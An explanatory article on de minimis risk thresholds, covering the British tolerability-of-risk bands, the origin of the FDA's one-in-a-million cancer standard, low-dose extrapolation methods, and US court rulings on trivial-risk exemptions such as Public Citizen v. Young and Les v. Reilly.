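# De minimis risk thresholds: when a danger is too remote to act on

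## What it means to call a risk too small to act on

A *de minimis* risk is one so small that a decision-maker may legitimately leave it out of a decision. People who walk to the corner shop for milk, for example, know that a car might hit them, but hardly any of them estimate the chance or weigh it against the milk. The term comes from the legal maxim *de minimis non curat lex* (the law does not concern itself with trifles). Regulators of food, chemicals and radiation adopted it for dangers to health, and they often attach a number to it. For instance, an agency may decide that a substance needs no rule if it adds less than one in a million to a person's lifetime chance of cancer. Officials still disagree about where to set such a threshold, and philosophers disagree about whether a rational person may use one at all.

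Chris Whipple, an analyst at the Electric Power Research Institute, discussed the subject in the National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*. He wrote that an agency can use the idea to set a standard or to decide that none is necessary. A police officer uses it when he lets off a driver who was one mile an hour over the speed limit. Whipple thought demand for a consistent rule had grown by the mid-1980s partly because chemists could detect hazardous substances at parts per billion or even per trillion. Nobody would have noticed such exposures a decade earlier, and agencies had more candidates for regulation than they could handle case by case.

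An agency may pass over a small risk simply because it is busy. Whipple (1987), in the workshop proceedings *De Minimis Risk*, explains that the radiation office of the US Environmental Protection Agency preferred to call such a risk "below regulatory concern", which means only that acting on it would waste the agency's limited resources. Calling the same risk de minimis is a value judgement that it is too small for society to care about. At the workshop, Richard Ayres objected that a de minimis policy would lend undeserved moral legitimacy to creating small risks, and Whipple added that this might carry over into the courts and limit what victims could claim.

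### Ignoring, accepting and tolerating

A patient may take a medicine with a high risk of side effects because the expected benefit is large enough. *Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson 2020) uses this case to distinguish accepting a risk from ignoring it. An acceptable risk is one that somebody considered and then took, often for a benefit, and it need not be small. A de minimis rule excludes a danger from the risk analysis and the deliberation that follows, so nobody weighs it against a benefit.

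Someone needs a rough idea of a risk's size before calling it too small to act on. Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, includes this step in his definition. He says a government procedure contains a de minimis criterion if it requires the official to find out whether the probability of some outcome is above or below a low threshold, and if the answer affects the choice in some way. This definition also covers rules that treat small risks differently without dismissing them. Mumpower (1986), in *An Analysis of the de minimis Strategy for Risk Management*, uses a stricter version, which defines risks below the threshold as trivial and exempts them from further consideration.

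Tolerating a risk means living with it to gain certain benefits, while somebody keeps it under control and keeps looking for ways to reduce it. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of workplace safety, defined the word this way in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). It warned that "tolerable" does not mean "acceptable", because people may put up with a risk they would not agree to without reservation.

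If a safer drug comes on the market, the patient has reason to reconsider the risk of the old one. If a cheaper guard rail becomes available, a factory that tolerated a risk of falls may have to fit it. But someone who has classed a risk as de minimis would ignore such changes and reconsider the risk only if evidence showed that it was larger than they had supposed.

Ordinary usage blurs these distinctions. Fischhoff, in *Acceptable Risk*, described the "acceptable level of risk" as perhaps the most widely sought quantity in the management of hazardous technologies, a level below which a technology could operate freely. Such a level depends only on the size of the risk, which makes it much closer to a de minimis threshold than to the patient's choice. A de minimis rule appeals to officials because it lets an agency drop very small risks without publicly trading risk against cost. The National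 Academy of Engineering's *De Minimis Risk and Conflicting Social Objectives* (1986) points out that many people find such open trade-offs offensive and that some laws forbid them.

### Small in probability, or small in expected harm

The word "risk" is part of the problem. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) lists several technical meanings, including the probability of an unwanted event and the statistical expectation value of unwanted events. A threshold for "small" risks is quite different under these two meanings.

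The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose that each year a shopkeeper faces a one in ten chance of a cracked window that costs £100 to replace and a one in a thousand chance of a burglary that costs £20,000. The expected loss is £10 from the window plus £20 from the burglary, or £30 in total, so the rarer event contributes more. If the shopkeeper ignored every outcome with a probability below one in 500, he would leave out the burglary and calculate an expected loss of £10.

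According to Lundgren and Stefánsson, the philosopher Martin Peterson applies the threshold to probability alone, so a risk is de minimis if it is unlikely enough to happen, however severe the harm would be. Joseph Fiksel, who advised the US National Science Foundation on de minimis rules, applies it to expected value, which is probability times harm. For many risks the choice makes no difference. For example, Lundgren and Stefánsson mention the electromagnetic fields of mobile phones as a potential de minimis risk under either definition.

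The two rules give different results for rare disasters. Suppose, for illustration, that Peterson's threshold is a probability of one in a million a year and Fiksel's is 0.001 expected deaths a year. A chemical store has a one in ten million chance each year of an explosion that would kill 100,000 people. Under the probability rule, the explosion can be ignored. But its expected toll is 0.01 deaths a year, ten times Fiksel's limit, so it still counts under the expected-harm rule. The results are reversed for a single maintenance worker with a one in 10,000 chance of dying in a fall this year. That risk is above Peterson's threshold, but its expected toll of 0.0001 deaths is well below Fiksel's, so the expected-harm rule would allow it to be ignored, which few people would be happy to tell the worker.

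Neither rule looks safe if applied mechanically, though its advocates may not have intended it to be used that way. Peterson could set a lower probability limit for worse outcomes, which would bring his rule closer to Fiksel's. Fiksel insisted that nobody can call a risk de minimis without asking which activity causes it and who bears it, and Whipple reports that nobody at the workshop challenged this.

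### Units, and the number of people exposed

A probability of harm means little without the period or activity it covers. Regulators of carcinogens usually use a lifetime, taken to be 70 years. Their most common limit, according to the University of Delaware's *Concept of a De Minimis Risk*, is an extra risk of one in a million over that span. Workplace risks are usually stated per year, and aviation risks per flight hour. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives the American limit for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing as one in a billion per flight hour. For an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year, that is three in a million per year. Nuclear engineers use the reactor-year, which is one reactor running for one year. If serious accidents occurred at a rate of one in 10,000 per reactor-year, a world with 400 reactors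 could expect one every 25 years.

Failure rates per flight hour or per reactor-year measure how often a machine fails. To convert that rate into a person's chance of death, one also needs to know how likely a failure is to kill and how much time the person spends aboard the aircraft or near the plant.

A lifetime risk of one in a million, spread evenly over 70 years, is about 1.4 in 100 million a year. In a population of 340 million, roughly that of the United States, it means about 340 cases over a lifetime, or five a year. If the limit were one in a million *per year*, there would be about 340 cases every year, and each person's lifetime risk would be about 1 in 14,000. "One in a million" can therefore mean two standards that differ by a factor of 70. The Open University's *Communicating risk* compares one in a million to about 30 seconds in a year, which illustrates the proportion but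 doesn't show whether the risk is per year or per lifetime.

Specialists confuse risk per person with risk per plant too. Ziosi and colleagues give the British nuclear limits, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, as risks of death "per plant-year". HSE states the same numbers as the yearly risk of death to one individual. If a plant has a thousand neighbours and each faces a yearly risk of 1 in a million, the plant would be expected to cause one death every thousand years on average. A risk of 1 in a million per plant-year would mean one death every million years.

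That confusion stems from the distinction between individual risk, the chance that one exposed person comes to harm over a stated period, and population risk, the expected number of people harmed among all those exposed. In the National Academies chapter's example, a yearly risk of death of one in a million produces 0.001 expected deaths a year among 1,000 people, and 230 among the 230 million people then living in the United States. A regulator who looked only at individual risk would treat the two cases alike, though common sense would justify far more effort in the second.

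Looking only at the total has the opposite problem, because a few people could face a grave danger without adding much to it. American agencies seem to have considered both individual risk and the total. Two studies in the volume Whipple edited found that agencies usually regulated a carcinogen when it imposed a lifetime risk above one in a million on the entire population, but that the threshold for small groups was closer to one in 10,000.

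### The British three-band scheme

British regulators use the best-known scheme that seems to include all three responses to risk: ignoring, accepting and tolerating it. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) first published the scheme in 1988 for nuclear power stations and extended it to other hazards in 2001. It sorts risks by the yearly chance that a given person dies from them.

| Band | Yearly risk of death to one person | What follows |
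|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The operator must reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | The operator must keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | HSE usually asks for nothing more unless a reasonably practicable measure is available |

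The stricter upper limit for the public applies to people who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society". HSE calls all these figures guidelines and concedes that the upper limits rarely have any effect. In 1999/2000 the death rate was about 1 in 21,000 a year in British construction and about 1 in 13,000 in farming, forestry and related work. Both rates were well within the tolerable band for workers.

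Most decisions therefore concern risks in the middle band, where the test is what engineers call ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". An operator has to take a further precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, was written for sites with major accident hazards and valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. It also mentioned a suggestion that operators near the top of the band should spend up to ten times the benefit. On those numbers, a sprinkler system that prevents an expected 0.2 deaths over its life is worth £330,000, and a plant close to the unacceptable limit might have to install it even if it cost £3 million.

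HSE justified the lower boundary by comparing it with the risk of death people already face, which averages about one in a hundred a year over a lifetime. An extra one in a million raises that risk by 0.01 per cent. Because old people account for so much of the average, it somewhat understates the proportional increase for younger people. Cyril Comar, a Cornell scientist whose 1979 editorial Whipple reprinted, gave the yearly risk of death for American children aged 5 to 14 as 1 in 2,849. An extra one in a million raises their risk by nearly 0.3 per cent, which is still small. Comar proposed a higher threshold than HSE's. He would have ignored "for the time being" any risk of about 1 in 100,000 a year or less, unless it carried no benefit or people could easily avoid it.

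Risks in the bottom band only partly match the idea of a de minimis risk, because somebody has to assess a risk to place it there and the duty to take reasonably practicable precautions still applies. HSE comes closer to a de minimis rule elsewhere in the same document, where it says that it does not expect employers to take account of hazards that are not a reasonably foreseeable cause of harm. Employers need not assess those hazards at all. Even this rule is not based purely on probability, because whether an employer should consider a foreseeable but unlikely event, such as an earthquake, depends on its consequences.

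HSE also has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards an accident at a major industrial site that would kill 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds one in 5,000 a year. At that frequency, an accident that kills exactly 50 people has an expected toll of 0.01 deaths a year. A factory whose 1,000 workers each face a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death has an expected toll ten times as high, yet its risk falls in the tolerable band. Expected deaths alone cannot explain the difference, and HSE does not claim they do. It took the limit from the risk that ministers had judged just tolerable for the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames.

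The scheme remains in force. HSE stated in June 2025 that it was moving the framework to new web pages and had no intention of changing its principles, and the tolerability of risk remains central to the decisions of ONR, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation. HSE applies the numbers loosely, as its treatment of domestic gas shows. Between 1994 and 1999, fires, explosions and carbon monoxide from gas killed about one person in 1.5 million a year in Great Britain, which is below the broadly acceptable line. HSE still took enforcement action, because some of the deaths occurred where landlords had skipped a simple safety check on the heating and left their tenants, often young people, at far more than the average risk.

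## The one-in-a-million cancer standard

American food and chemical regulators also use one in a million, but as a lifetime risk of cancer from one substance, not a yearly risk of death. Their figure comes from a statistician's working assumption about laboratory animals, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adapted in the 1970s to decide how much of a cancer-causing drug could remain in meat.

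### Why carcinogens needed a different rule

For most poisons, toxicologists assumed that a small enough dose does nothing. They found the highest dose at which test animals did no worse than untreated ones, then divided it by a safety factor, such as 100, to allow for differences between animals and people. Crump, in *Cancer Risk Assessment and the Biostatistical Revolution of the 1970s*, describes how scientists came to doubt this method for cancer because they had realised that a mutation in a single cell could start a tumour. If so, even the smallest dose might add some risk.

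In 1976, Crump, a mathematician who worked on the replacement, and three colleagues gave another reason. People already get cancer without the chemical. If the chemical adds to a process that is already causing tumours, under almost any model a small dose raises the risk roughly in proportion to the dose.

Experiments could not settle the question, because a typical study gives each dose to no more than about 50 animals. Suppose 10 of 50 treated rats develop a tumour, and so do 10 of 50 untreated rats. Crump calculates that the chemical could still be adding up to 8 percentage points to the risk, and the usual textbook approximation gives about 13. Even 8 points is 80,000 times one in a million. To be fairly sure of seeing at least one tumour from a one-in-a-million risk, a laboratory would need about three million rats, of a strain that never developed the tumour otherwise.

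In 1958 Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which barred any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, whatever the amount. In the 1960s it made an exception for carcinogenic drugs given to farm animals, as long as "no residue" turned up in the food. One such drug was diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that farmers used to make cattle grow faster. Doctors had also prescribed DES to pregnant women, and in 1970 researchers identified it as the probable cause of vaginal cancers in some of those women's daughters.

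Whether a residue is detected depends on how sensitive the instrument is. Rodricks, in *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington*, recalls that when he worked at the FDA in the early 1970s, analytical chemists in effect determined what counted as safe. The agency had limited aflatoxin, a potent carcinogen that a mould produces in peanuts, to 30 micrograms per kilogram of food because chemists could not reliably detect less. It cut the limit to 20 as their methods improved. By 1972 they could detect 2, but enforcing a limit of 2 would have meant discarding a large part of the crop. The FDA could also allow more of a strong carcinogen than of a weak one because the strong one was harder to detect.

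### From a rat experiment to a limit for meat

The alternative was to choose a tiny lifetime cancer risk and estimate the dose of a carcinogen that would produce it. That dose is called a *virtually safe dose*.

Researchers first test a drug at large doses, because small ones would cause too few extra tumours to notice among 50 animals. Suppose that 5 of 50 untreated rats (10 per cent) get tumours. Of 50 rats that eat 36 milligrams of the drug per kilogram of body weight every day, 20 (40 per cent) get tumours. The drug has added 0.3 to the risk of getting a tumour.

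The next step is to convert the rats' dose into a human one. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) originally assumed that animals and people run the same risk from the same dose per unit of body surface, which it estimated from body weight. A 70-kilogram person would therefore run the same risk as a 350-gram rat at about one-sixth of the dose per kilogram, so the human equivalent of 36 milligrams is about 6 milligrams.

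The next step is to extrapolate to low doses, most simply by drawing a straight line from the added risk of 0.3 at 6 milligrams down to zero added risk at zero dose. Each milligram adds 0.05, so the added risk is one in a million at 0.00002 milligrams per kilogram a day. For a 70-kilogram person, that is 1.4 micrograms a day. Someone who eats 200 grams of meat a day would reach this amount if the meat contained 7 parts per billion, so that becomes the limit. Anyone who wants to sell the drug must also supply a test that can detect that concentration.

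The EPA's first cancer assessments used a straight line of this kind, which, as Crump points out, took only a pencil and a ruler. The agency later began fitting a curve to the results at all the doses and adding a statistical margin. Under its 2005 guidelines, assessors usually calculate a cautious estimate of the dose that adds a fairly large risk, such as 10 per cent, and draw a straight line down from there. They can go back to safety factors if there is good evidence that a chemical's effect does not follow a straight line at low doses. By 2018 the EPA had found enough evidence of this for only two chemicals, chloroform and carbon tetrachloride.

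The virtually safe dose depends heavily on the assumption that risk rises in a straight line with dose. If the cattle drug's added risk were still 0.3 at 6 milligrams but rose with the cube of the dose, the virtually safe dose would be about 4,500 times higher. It is often impossible to tell from the data which kind of curve is right. Crump fitted two versions of a standard cancer model to one set of sample data, and both matched the tumour counts reasonably well. But near zero dose, the added risk followed a straight line in one version and the cube of the dose in the other.

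Some critics thought this made the whole exercise useless. Umberto Saffiotti of the National Cancer Institute wrote in 1977 that no method could reliably predict how people would respond to a chemical known to be carcinogenic only from experiments. Rodricks thought most of the criticisms were true but missed the point. An agency that declines to estimate a risk must still set some limit, and it will have no idea how well that limit protects anyone. He came to believe that risk assessors could not calculate accurate low-dose risks but could calculate useful upper bounds. The 340 American cases implied by a lifetime risk of one in a million are therefore closer to an upper bound than to a forecast, and the true number could be far lower.

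### How one in 100 million became one in a million

The first published target was much smaller, a lifetime risk of one in 100 million. Shortly before Thanksgiving in 1959, inspectors found traces of a carcinogenic weedkiller in cranberries, and the federal health secretary advised people not to buy any. His department then asked the National Cancer Institute which carcinogens were safe and at what levels. Two of the institute's scientists, Nathan Mantel and Ray Bryan, proposed a method in 1961. They needed a definition of "safe", so they assumed the one-in-100-million figure. *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (Kelly, 1991) reports Mantel's explanation of the number: "We just pulled it out of a hat."

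Mantel and Bryan used a curve based on the normal distribution instead of a straight line. They assumed that every tenfold cut in dose moves the risk one standard deviation further into the tail. A risk of 0.3 lies about 0.5 standard deviations below the mean, and a risk of one in 100 million lies about 5.6 below it. The invented cattle drug would therefore need just over five tenfold cuts in dose, a reduction by a factor of about 120,000.

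The FDA proposed this method for animal drugs in 1973, with Mantel and Bryan's figure. Its general counsel, Peter Barton Hutt, then led the effort to turn the proposal into a workable rule. After discussions with Rodricks and other scientists, he proposed a risk of one in a million instead, calculated by straight-line extrapolation. He also dropped the word "virtually", saying that the FDA did not permit added carcinogens at doses that were only virtually safe.

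When the FDA raised the permitted risk a hundredfold, from one in 100 million to one in a million, it also replaced Mantel and Bryan's curve with a straight line. Their curve is extremely flat near zero, so it gives very low risks for small doses. For the cattle drug, leaving aside the statistical margins, their method at one in 100 million would allow about 17 parts per billion in meat, while the straight line at one in a million allows 7. The new standard would therefore have been stricter for this drug.

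Kelly and Rodricks both date the new rule to 1977. The National Academies' *Review of Acceptable Cancer Risk Levels* cites a 1979 notice and attributes the change to public comment. But Kelly found that the FDA had received only two responses, even though the commissioner had specifically asked for views on the one-in-a-million figure.

The FDA banned DES for cattle in 1979, partly because the residues chemists could detect carried more than the permitted risk. Experts for the industry had disputed the risk calculation. Elwood Jensen, who studied hormones and cancer at the University of Chicago, testified that natural oestrogens could duplicate every cancer-promoting effect of DES he knew of. Meat and the people who eat it already contain such hormones, so on this view a trace of DES would add almost nothing to a harmless background. Rodricks and his colleagues judged the evidence for this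 too weak, and had evidence that DES differed from the natural hormones.

The FDA had treated meat as having "no residue" if the drug left in it posed less than the permitted risk, although chemists might well be able to detect some. *Revision of the Definition of the Term "No Residue"* (FDA, 2002) proposed deleting this definition because the Justice Department had concluded that the law did not support it. The FDA later deleted it in a final rule, but in its regulations for animal drugs, the agency (2018) still assumed that a residue causes no significant increase in cancer risk if it corresponds to a maximum lifetime risk of one in a million "in the test animals".

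### Kelly's search for the origin

By 1991 agencies were applying the one-in-a-million standard to pesticides, groundwater and hazardous waste. Kelly, who worked at a toxicology firm, searched the literature for the reason behind the figure, then contacted the White House, the EPA, the FDA, Greenpeace, two former heads of the EPA and many others. No official at any agency using the figure could tell her what it was based on. One told her, "You really shouldn't be asking these questions." Another had assumed that somebody liked the sound of the phrase, and a third thought it was the chance of being hit by lightning.

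The survey was informal, and Kelly does not say how many people she asked. The number did have a documented origin, which she traced to the FDA's notices and Mantel and Bryan's paper, but the officials had no memory of this history. A former FDA lawyer told her that people had repeated the figure so often that it came to look like firm policy.

Kelly also complained that later agencies used one in a million as the most risk they would accept, although the FDA had called that level "essentially zero" and had said that it was not defining an acceptable level of residues. She compared this to setting the speed limit at one mile an hour because a car moving that slowly is practically standing still. In the terms used earlier, the agencies had turned a de minimis threshold into a limit of acceptable risk. Kelly was mainly concerned with the cost of cleaning up waste sites, and she may have overstated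 how common the confusion was, since her own examples include several agencies that accepted much higher risks.

### A range instead of a single line

The EPA came to use one in a million as the lower end of a range. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled on the agency's limit for vinyl chloride, a carcinogenic gas used to make plastic. It held that the EPA had to decide what level was safe before considering cost, although "safe" did not have to mean risk-free. The agency responded with a two-part policy, which it applied to benzene emissions in 1989. Under this policy, a lifetime cancer risk of about one in 10,000 might be acceptable for the most exposed person, but the agency would then try to bring as many people as possible below one in a million.

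A family living beside a chemical plant could therefore face a hundred times the risk the EPA was aiming for in the rest of the town. The policy follows the distinction between individual and population risk. According to the National Academies, the EPA has repeatedly refused to set a single acceptable level of risk for every circumstance. The Academies' review describes one in a million as the de minimis level, below which the agency almost never regulates, and one in 10,000 as *de manifestis*, a risk so plainly serious that the agency almost always acts.

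The EPA's 1986 manual for Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites, recommended remedies that would leave a cancer risk between one in 10,000 and one in 10 million. In 1990 the agency raised the lower end to one in a million and called it a "point of departure" for choosing a target, so a site does not have to reach it.

| Who used it, and for what | Lifetime cancer risk |
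|---|---|
| Mantel and Bryan's working definition of "safe" (1961) | 1 in 100 million |
| FDA, drug residues in meat | 1 in 1 million |
| FDA, industrial chemicals called PCBs in fish | 1 in 10,000 |
| EPA, hazardous air pollutants | 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person, 1 in 1 million for as many people as possible |
| EPA, Superfund sites (1990) | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| World Health Organization, drinking water | 1 in 100,000 |
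| California, warnings under Proposition 65 | 1 in 100,000 |

The agencies sometimes chose a different number for practical reasons. For PCBs, the FDA considered how widespread the contamination was and how much people benefit from eating fish. The World Health Organization did not say how it had chosen one in 100,000. California's figure determines whether a business must warn people that it is exposing them to a carcinogen, so a product that exceeds it can stay on sale with a warning label. For workplaces, American regulators have used a much higher figure, about one in a thousand.

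Regulators were often more lenient than the standard. A 1988 study cited by the National Academies found that, after regulation, 70 per cent of the carcinogens it examined still carried an estimated risk above one in a million, and 30 per cent carried one above one in 10,000. The EPA had tolerated estimated risks of about 3 in 1,000 from zinc-oxide plants. The same review notes that high individual risks from benzene were considered tolerable when the expected number of extra cancers in the population was insignificant. Kelly cites an analysis of 132 federal decisions, which found that in practice regulators accepted a risk of about one in 10,000.

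### What people themselves call negligible

Officials and scientists had chosen all these numbers. In a survey published in 2023, Adam Finkel and Branden Johnson instead asked members of the public which risks they considered too small to matter. They taught respondents some probability and tested how well they could use it. Respondents then imagined that chemicals or radiation from a consumer product might give someone a rare, incurable and quickly fatal disease, and filled in the blank in "1 in ___" with the probability they would regard as "effectively zero". Finkel and Johnson reminded them that there were many other deadly hazards and that the probabilities could add up. A separate survey of 577 people asked about costs.

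Shrader-Frechette (2024), in *Finkel, Johnson, and empirical elicitations of risk magnitudes*, calls this the first formal, quantitative study of the question. She reports that the answers varied widely but support the usual de minimis level of one in a million. She doubts that all the respondents could handle such numbers. On a test of four elementary probability questions, 30 per cent of those in the risk survey got none right, 43 per cent got one or two, and 27 per cent got three or four. The sample was also younger and better educated than the average American adult, so a more representative group might have done worse.

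The wording may also have mattered. Finkel and Johnson wanted a level that would hold in any context, but people choose to buy consumer products and expect some benefit from them. Shrader-Frechette cites earlier research in which the public seemed to demand that involuntary risks be a thousand times smaller than voluntary ones with the same benefit. She also wonders whether respondents would have called another exposure "effectively zero" if they had known how many industrial chemicals their bodies already contained.

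Some respondents may have written "one in a million" because it is a stock phrase for something that hardly ever happens. Those who meant it literally were judging a slightly different risk from the one regulators calculate. Finkel and Johnson told them to assume that scientists could confirm the probability exactly and that the outcome was death. The FDA's figure is a cautious estimate of the chance of getting cancer, which many patients survive. A regulator who uses the same number therefore applies a stricter standard than these respondents endorsed, provided they were thinking of a lifetime's exposure.

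## When US agencies may make exceptions for trivial risks

If Congress orders the EPA to control every source of a pollutant, the agency needs a legal reason to exempt a source that emits hardly any. American courts found one in the old maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. Judges had long used it to avoid spending time on petty disputes, such as a landlord suing over rent that is a penny short. In 1968 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to agencies, wrote that the same idea had a place in the government's regulatory programmes. In two 1979 rulings, Judge Harold Leventhal developed that remark into a power agencies could use.

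### Plastic bottles and small polluters

The D.C. Circuit's *Monsanto v. Kennedy* (1979) concerned plastic drink bottles that contained traces of acrylonitrile, a chemical that had harmed laboratory animals. The head of the FDA classed acrylonitrile as a "food additive", which required the manufacturers to prove it safe, and he banned the bottles. Tests on the newest bottle had found none of the chemical in the liquid, but they could not detect less than 10 parts per billion. He inferred from bottles that released more acrylonitrile that some must be entering the drink, and wrote that any amount was enough to make a substance an additive. Because any two substances in contact exchange a few molecules, this reasoning would apply to almost every bottle, tin and wrapper.

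Leventhal did not believe Congress had meant to regulate single molecules. He held that the FDA could leave a substance out of the definition of a food additive if so little of it reached the food that it raised no health concern, even with a wide margin of safety. The agency would have to justify such an exemption, but the court would rarely interfere if it applied the definition literally. Leventhal sent the case back partly because the head of the FDA might not have realised that he had a choice. By then chemists could detect 0.1 parts per billion, and Monsanto no longer denied that the tested bottle leached the substance.

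The other ruling, the D.C. Circuit's *Alabama Power v. Costle* (1979), dealt with air pollution. The Clean Air Act required anyone building a large industrial plant in an area with clean air to get a permit, which meant assessing the plant's effect on the air and installing the best available controls. The EPA waived these two requirements for plants that would emit less than 50 tons of any pollutant a year with their controls running. It expected 2,400 applications from such plants and thought reviewing them would cost far more than the small reduction in pollution was worth.

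The court rejected that argument. Unless Congress has been "extraordinarily rigid", Leventhal wrote, an agency can probably exempt cases in which regulation would bring "a gain of trivial or no value". The agency has to prove that the gain is trivial. It cannot use this power when a regulation would do some real good but the agency thinks it would cost too much.

Suppose a statute requires a filter on every factory chimney that emits lead. The EPA could exempt a factory that emits a gram a year, with no conceivable effect on health. At a second factory, a filter would prevent one death every ten years and cost $100 million. Officials could not waive this filter just because they thought it cost far too much for the benefit, since it would do what Congress wanted and waiving it would change the law. They could weigh the cost only if the statute allowed it. British operators may weigh costs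 against benefits because the law requires them to do only what is reasonably practicable.

Leventhal conceded that the difference between a trivial gain and one not worth its cost is a matter of degree. He also recognised a separate excuse for an agency that lacks the money, staff or time to do everything a statute requires. But the EPA was only predicting that it would be overwhelmed, and he quoted an earlier warning that officials might turn such an excuse into "the daily bread of convenience".

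This made little practical difference to the plants, because the court had decided on other grounds that the permit rules covered only plants emitting at least 100 tons a year after controls. A plant below 50 tons therefore no longer needed an exemption. Leventhal offered his test as guidance in case the EPA tried again, and the same court treated it as the governing standard eight years later.

### Two dyes with almost no risk

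In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit had to decide whether the Delaney Clause was so "extraordinarily rigid" that it allowed no exception for trivial risks. Congress had extended the clause to colour additives in 1960, forbidding the FDA to approve any dye it found "to induce cancer in man or animal". In 1986 the FDA approved two dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, for externally applied cosmetics. It agreed that both caused cancer in laboratory animals, but a panel of government scientists had put the lifetime risk to people at no more than one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in 9 million for the red. The FDA claimed inherent authority to ignore risks that small, and suggested one in a million as the general cut-off. Public Citizen, a consumer group, challenged the approvals in court.

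If 340 million people each faced the risk estimated for the red dye, it would cause about 38 cancers over a lifetime, or roughly one every two years. The orange dye would have less than a 2 per cent chance of causing one. The judges accepted the estimates and agreed that the risks were trivial. A one-in-a-million lifetime risk is nine times the red dye's. The judges noted that a person runs that risk by eating one peanut every 250 days if it contains the permitted level of aflatoxin, or by spending 17 hours a year in Denver, where cosmic radiation is stronger than in Washington.

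The judges also thought a ban might make people less safe. The FDA could still approve toxic dyes that did not cause cancer, because the rule for other hazards did not demand zero risk. A manufacturer barred from using a dye with a cancer risk of one in 20 million might replace it with a toxic one with a risk of one in 10 million.

Judge Stephen Williams still ruled against the FDA, "with some reluctance". The clause automatically banned any dye found to cause cancer. A neighbouring provision required the FDA to consider exposure, cumulative effects and other factors when it judged other hazards, so Congress evidently knew how to give the agency discretion. In 1960, scientists had asked the House committee to let officials permit minute amounts of a carcinogen, and the committee refused. It relied on the testimony of Arthur Flemming, the health secretary who had warned the public about cranberries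 the year before, that nobody knew how to establish a safe dose.

The FDA replied that it claimed only to have found doses at which the risk was very small, not a safe dose in Flemming's sense, one at which a chemical causes no cancer at all. Williams thought this weakened the agency's case, because if Congress would not let officials approve a dose they believed to be harmless, it would hardly let them approve one they believed to carry a risk.

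After the lawsuits began, the FDA also argued that "induce cancer" was a term of art, so a dye that had given rats tumours might not "induce cancer" within the meaning of the clause if its risk to humans was trivial. The court considered this the same exception in different words.

Williams could see why Congress might have chosen such a blunt rule. Its members were alarmed about cancer and thought dyes were easy to give up. Congressman James Delaney, who gave the clause its name, had said that colour additives had "no value at all, except so-called eye appeal". If the rule had bad results, the FDA could ask Congress to change it, and Williams thought the time to do so "may well have arrived".

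After the ruling, the FDA could still decide that a trace of a carcinogen was too small to bring a product under the clause, but it could not exempt a dye that had itself caused cancer. Williams left in place a 1984 decision by another appeals court that let the agency approve Green No. 5. That court had allowed the dye, which contained a small amount of a carcinogenic impurity, because the dye as a whole had not caused cancer in tests.

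### The pesticide exception that Congress had to write

The Delaney Clause for food additives affected products that were much harder to give up. At the time, the EPA set limits for pesticide residues on raw crops and could consider a pesticide's benefits when doing so. Processed food was also legal if its residues stayed within the raw limit. But drying grapes into raisins can concentrate a residue. A residue above the raw limit counted as a food additive, and the clause banned additives that caused cancer.

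This had odd results. If the limit for two pesticides on grapes was 10 parts per million, a weak carcinogen that reached 11 in raisins would be illegal, while a strong one that stayed at 9 would be allowed. In 1988 the EPA tried to avoid such cases by permitting concentrated residues whose cancer risk was negligible. According to GAO, Congress's auditing office, the agency generally defined negligible as a lifetime risk of one in a million or less, calculated cautiously. According to the EPA's account in the Federal Register (1996), California, Public Citizen, the AFL-CIO union federation and others petitioned it in 1989 to withdraw several approvals. It withdrew some and kept the rest because it considered their risks de minimis.

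In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), the Ninth Circuit overturned the EPA's decision on four pesticides, including benomyl, which farmers used on fruit that became raisins and tomato products. The EPA had argued that Congress was not thinking of pesticides when it wrote the Delaney clause. The judges replied that Delaney had proposed it partly because the FDA had allowed small amounts of a carcinogenic pesticide, Aramite, in food. He wanted the door to carcinogens in food "slammed shut and locked". The court also quoted a textbook passage describing the clause as inflexible. Peter Barton Hutt, the former FDA lawyer who had proposed the one-in-a-million rule for meat, had co-written the textbook but was now on the EPA's side in the case.

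In 1993 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices* reported that at least 32 pesticides might be banned. The EPA's policy was also to cancel a pesticide's approval for a raw crop if the agency could not approve the residue in processed food, so residue in raisins could end a pesticide's use on grapes.

According to *The Consequences of Consensus* (Cross 1997), Congress passed the Food Quality Protection Act in 1996 largely to deal with the problems the Delaney Clause had caused for pesticides. The Act removed pesticide residues from the clause and held residues in raw and processed food to one standard, a reasonable certainty of no harm. Other food additives and colours stayed under the clause.

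### Red No. 3

The FDA applied that rule in January 2025 to Red No. 3, a dye used in food and medicines. Its order in the Federal Register (2025) relied on two studies in which large amounts of the dye gave male rats thyroid tumours. The dye seemed to cause the tumours by raising levels of a hormone to which rodents are much more sensitive than people. Researchers had not found cancers from the dye in female rats, mice, gerbils or dogs.

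The FDA estimated the highest human intake at 0.25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. A dose of 35.8 milligrams had no harmful thyroid effect in the rats. That is about 143 times the estimated intake, although the margin stated in the order is 210. The agency concluded that the dye met its ordinary standard of a reasonable certainty of no harm. It then revoked the approvals "as a matter of law", citing *Young* and *Les*. The revocations take effect in January 2027 for food and January 2028 for swallowed drugs.

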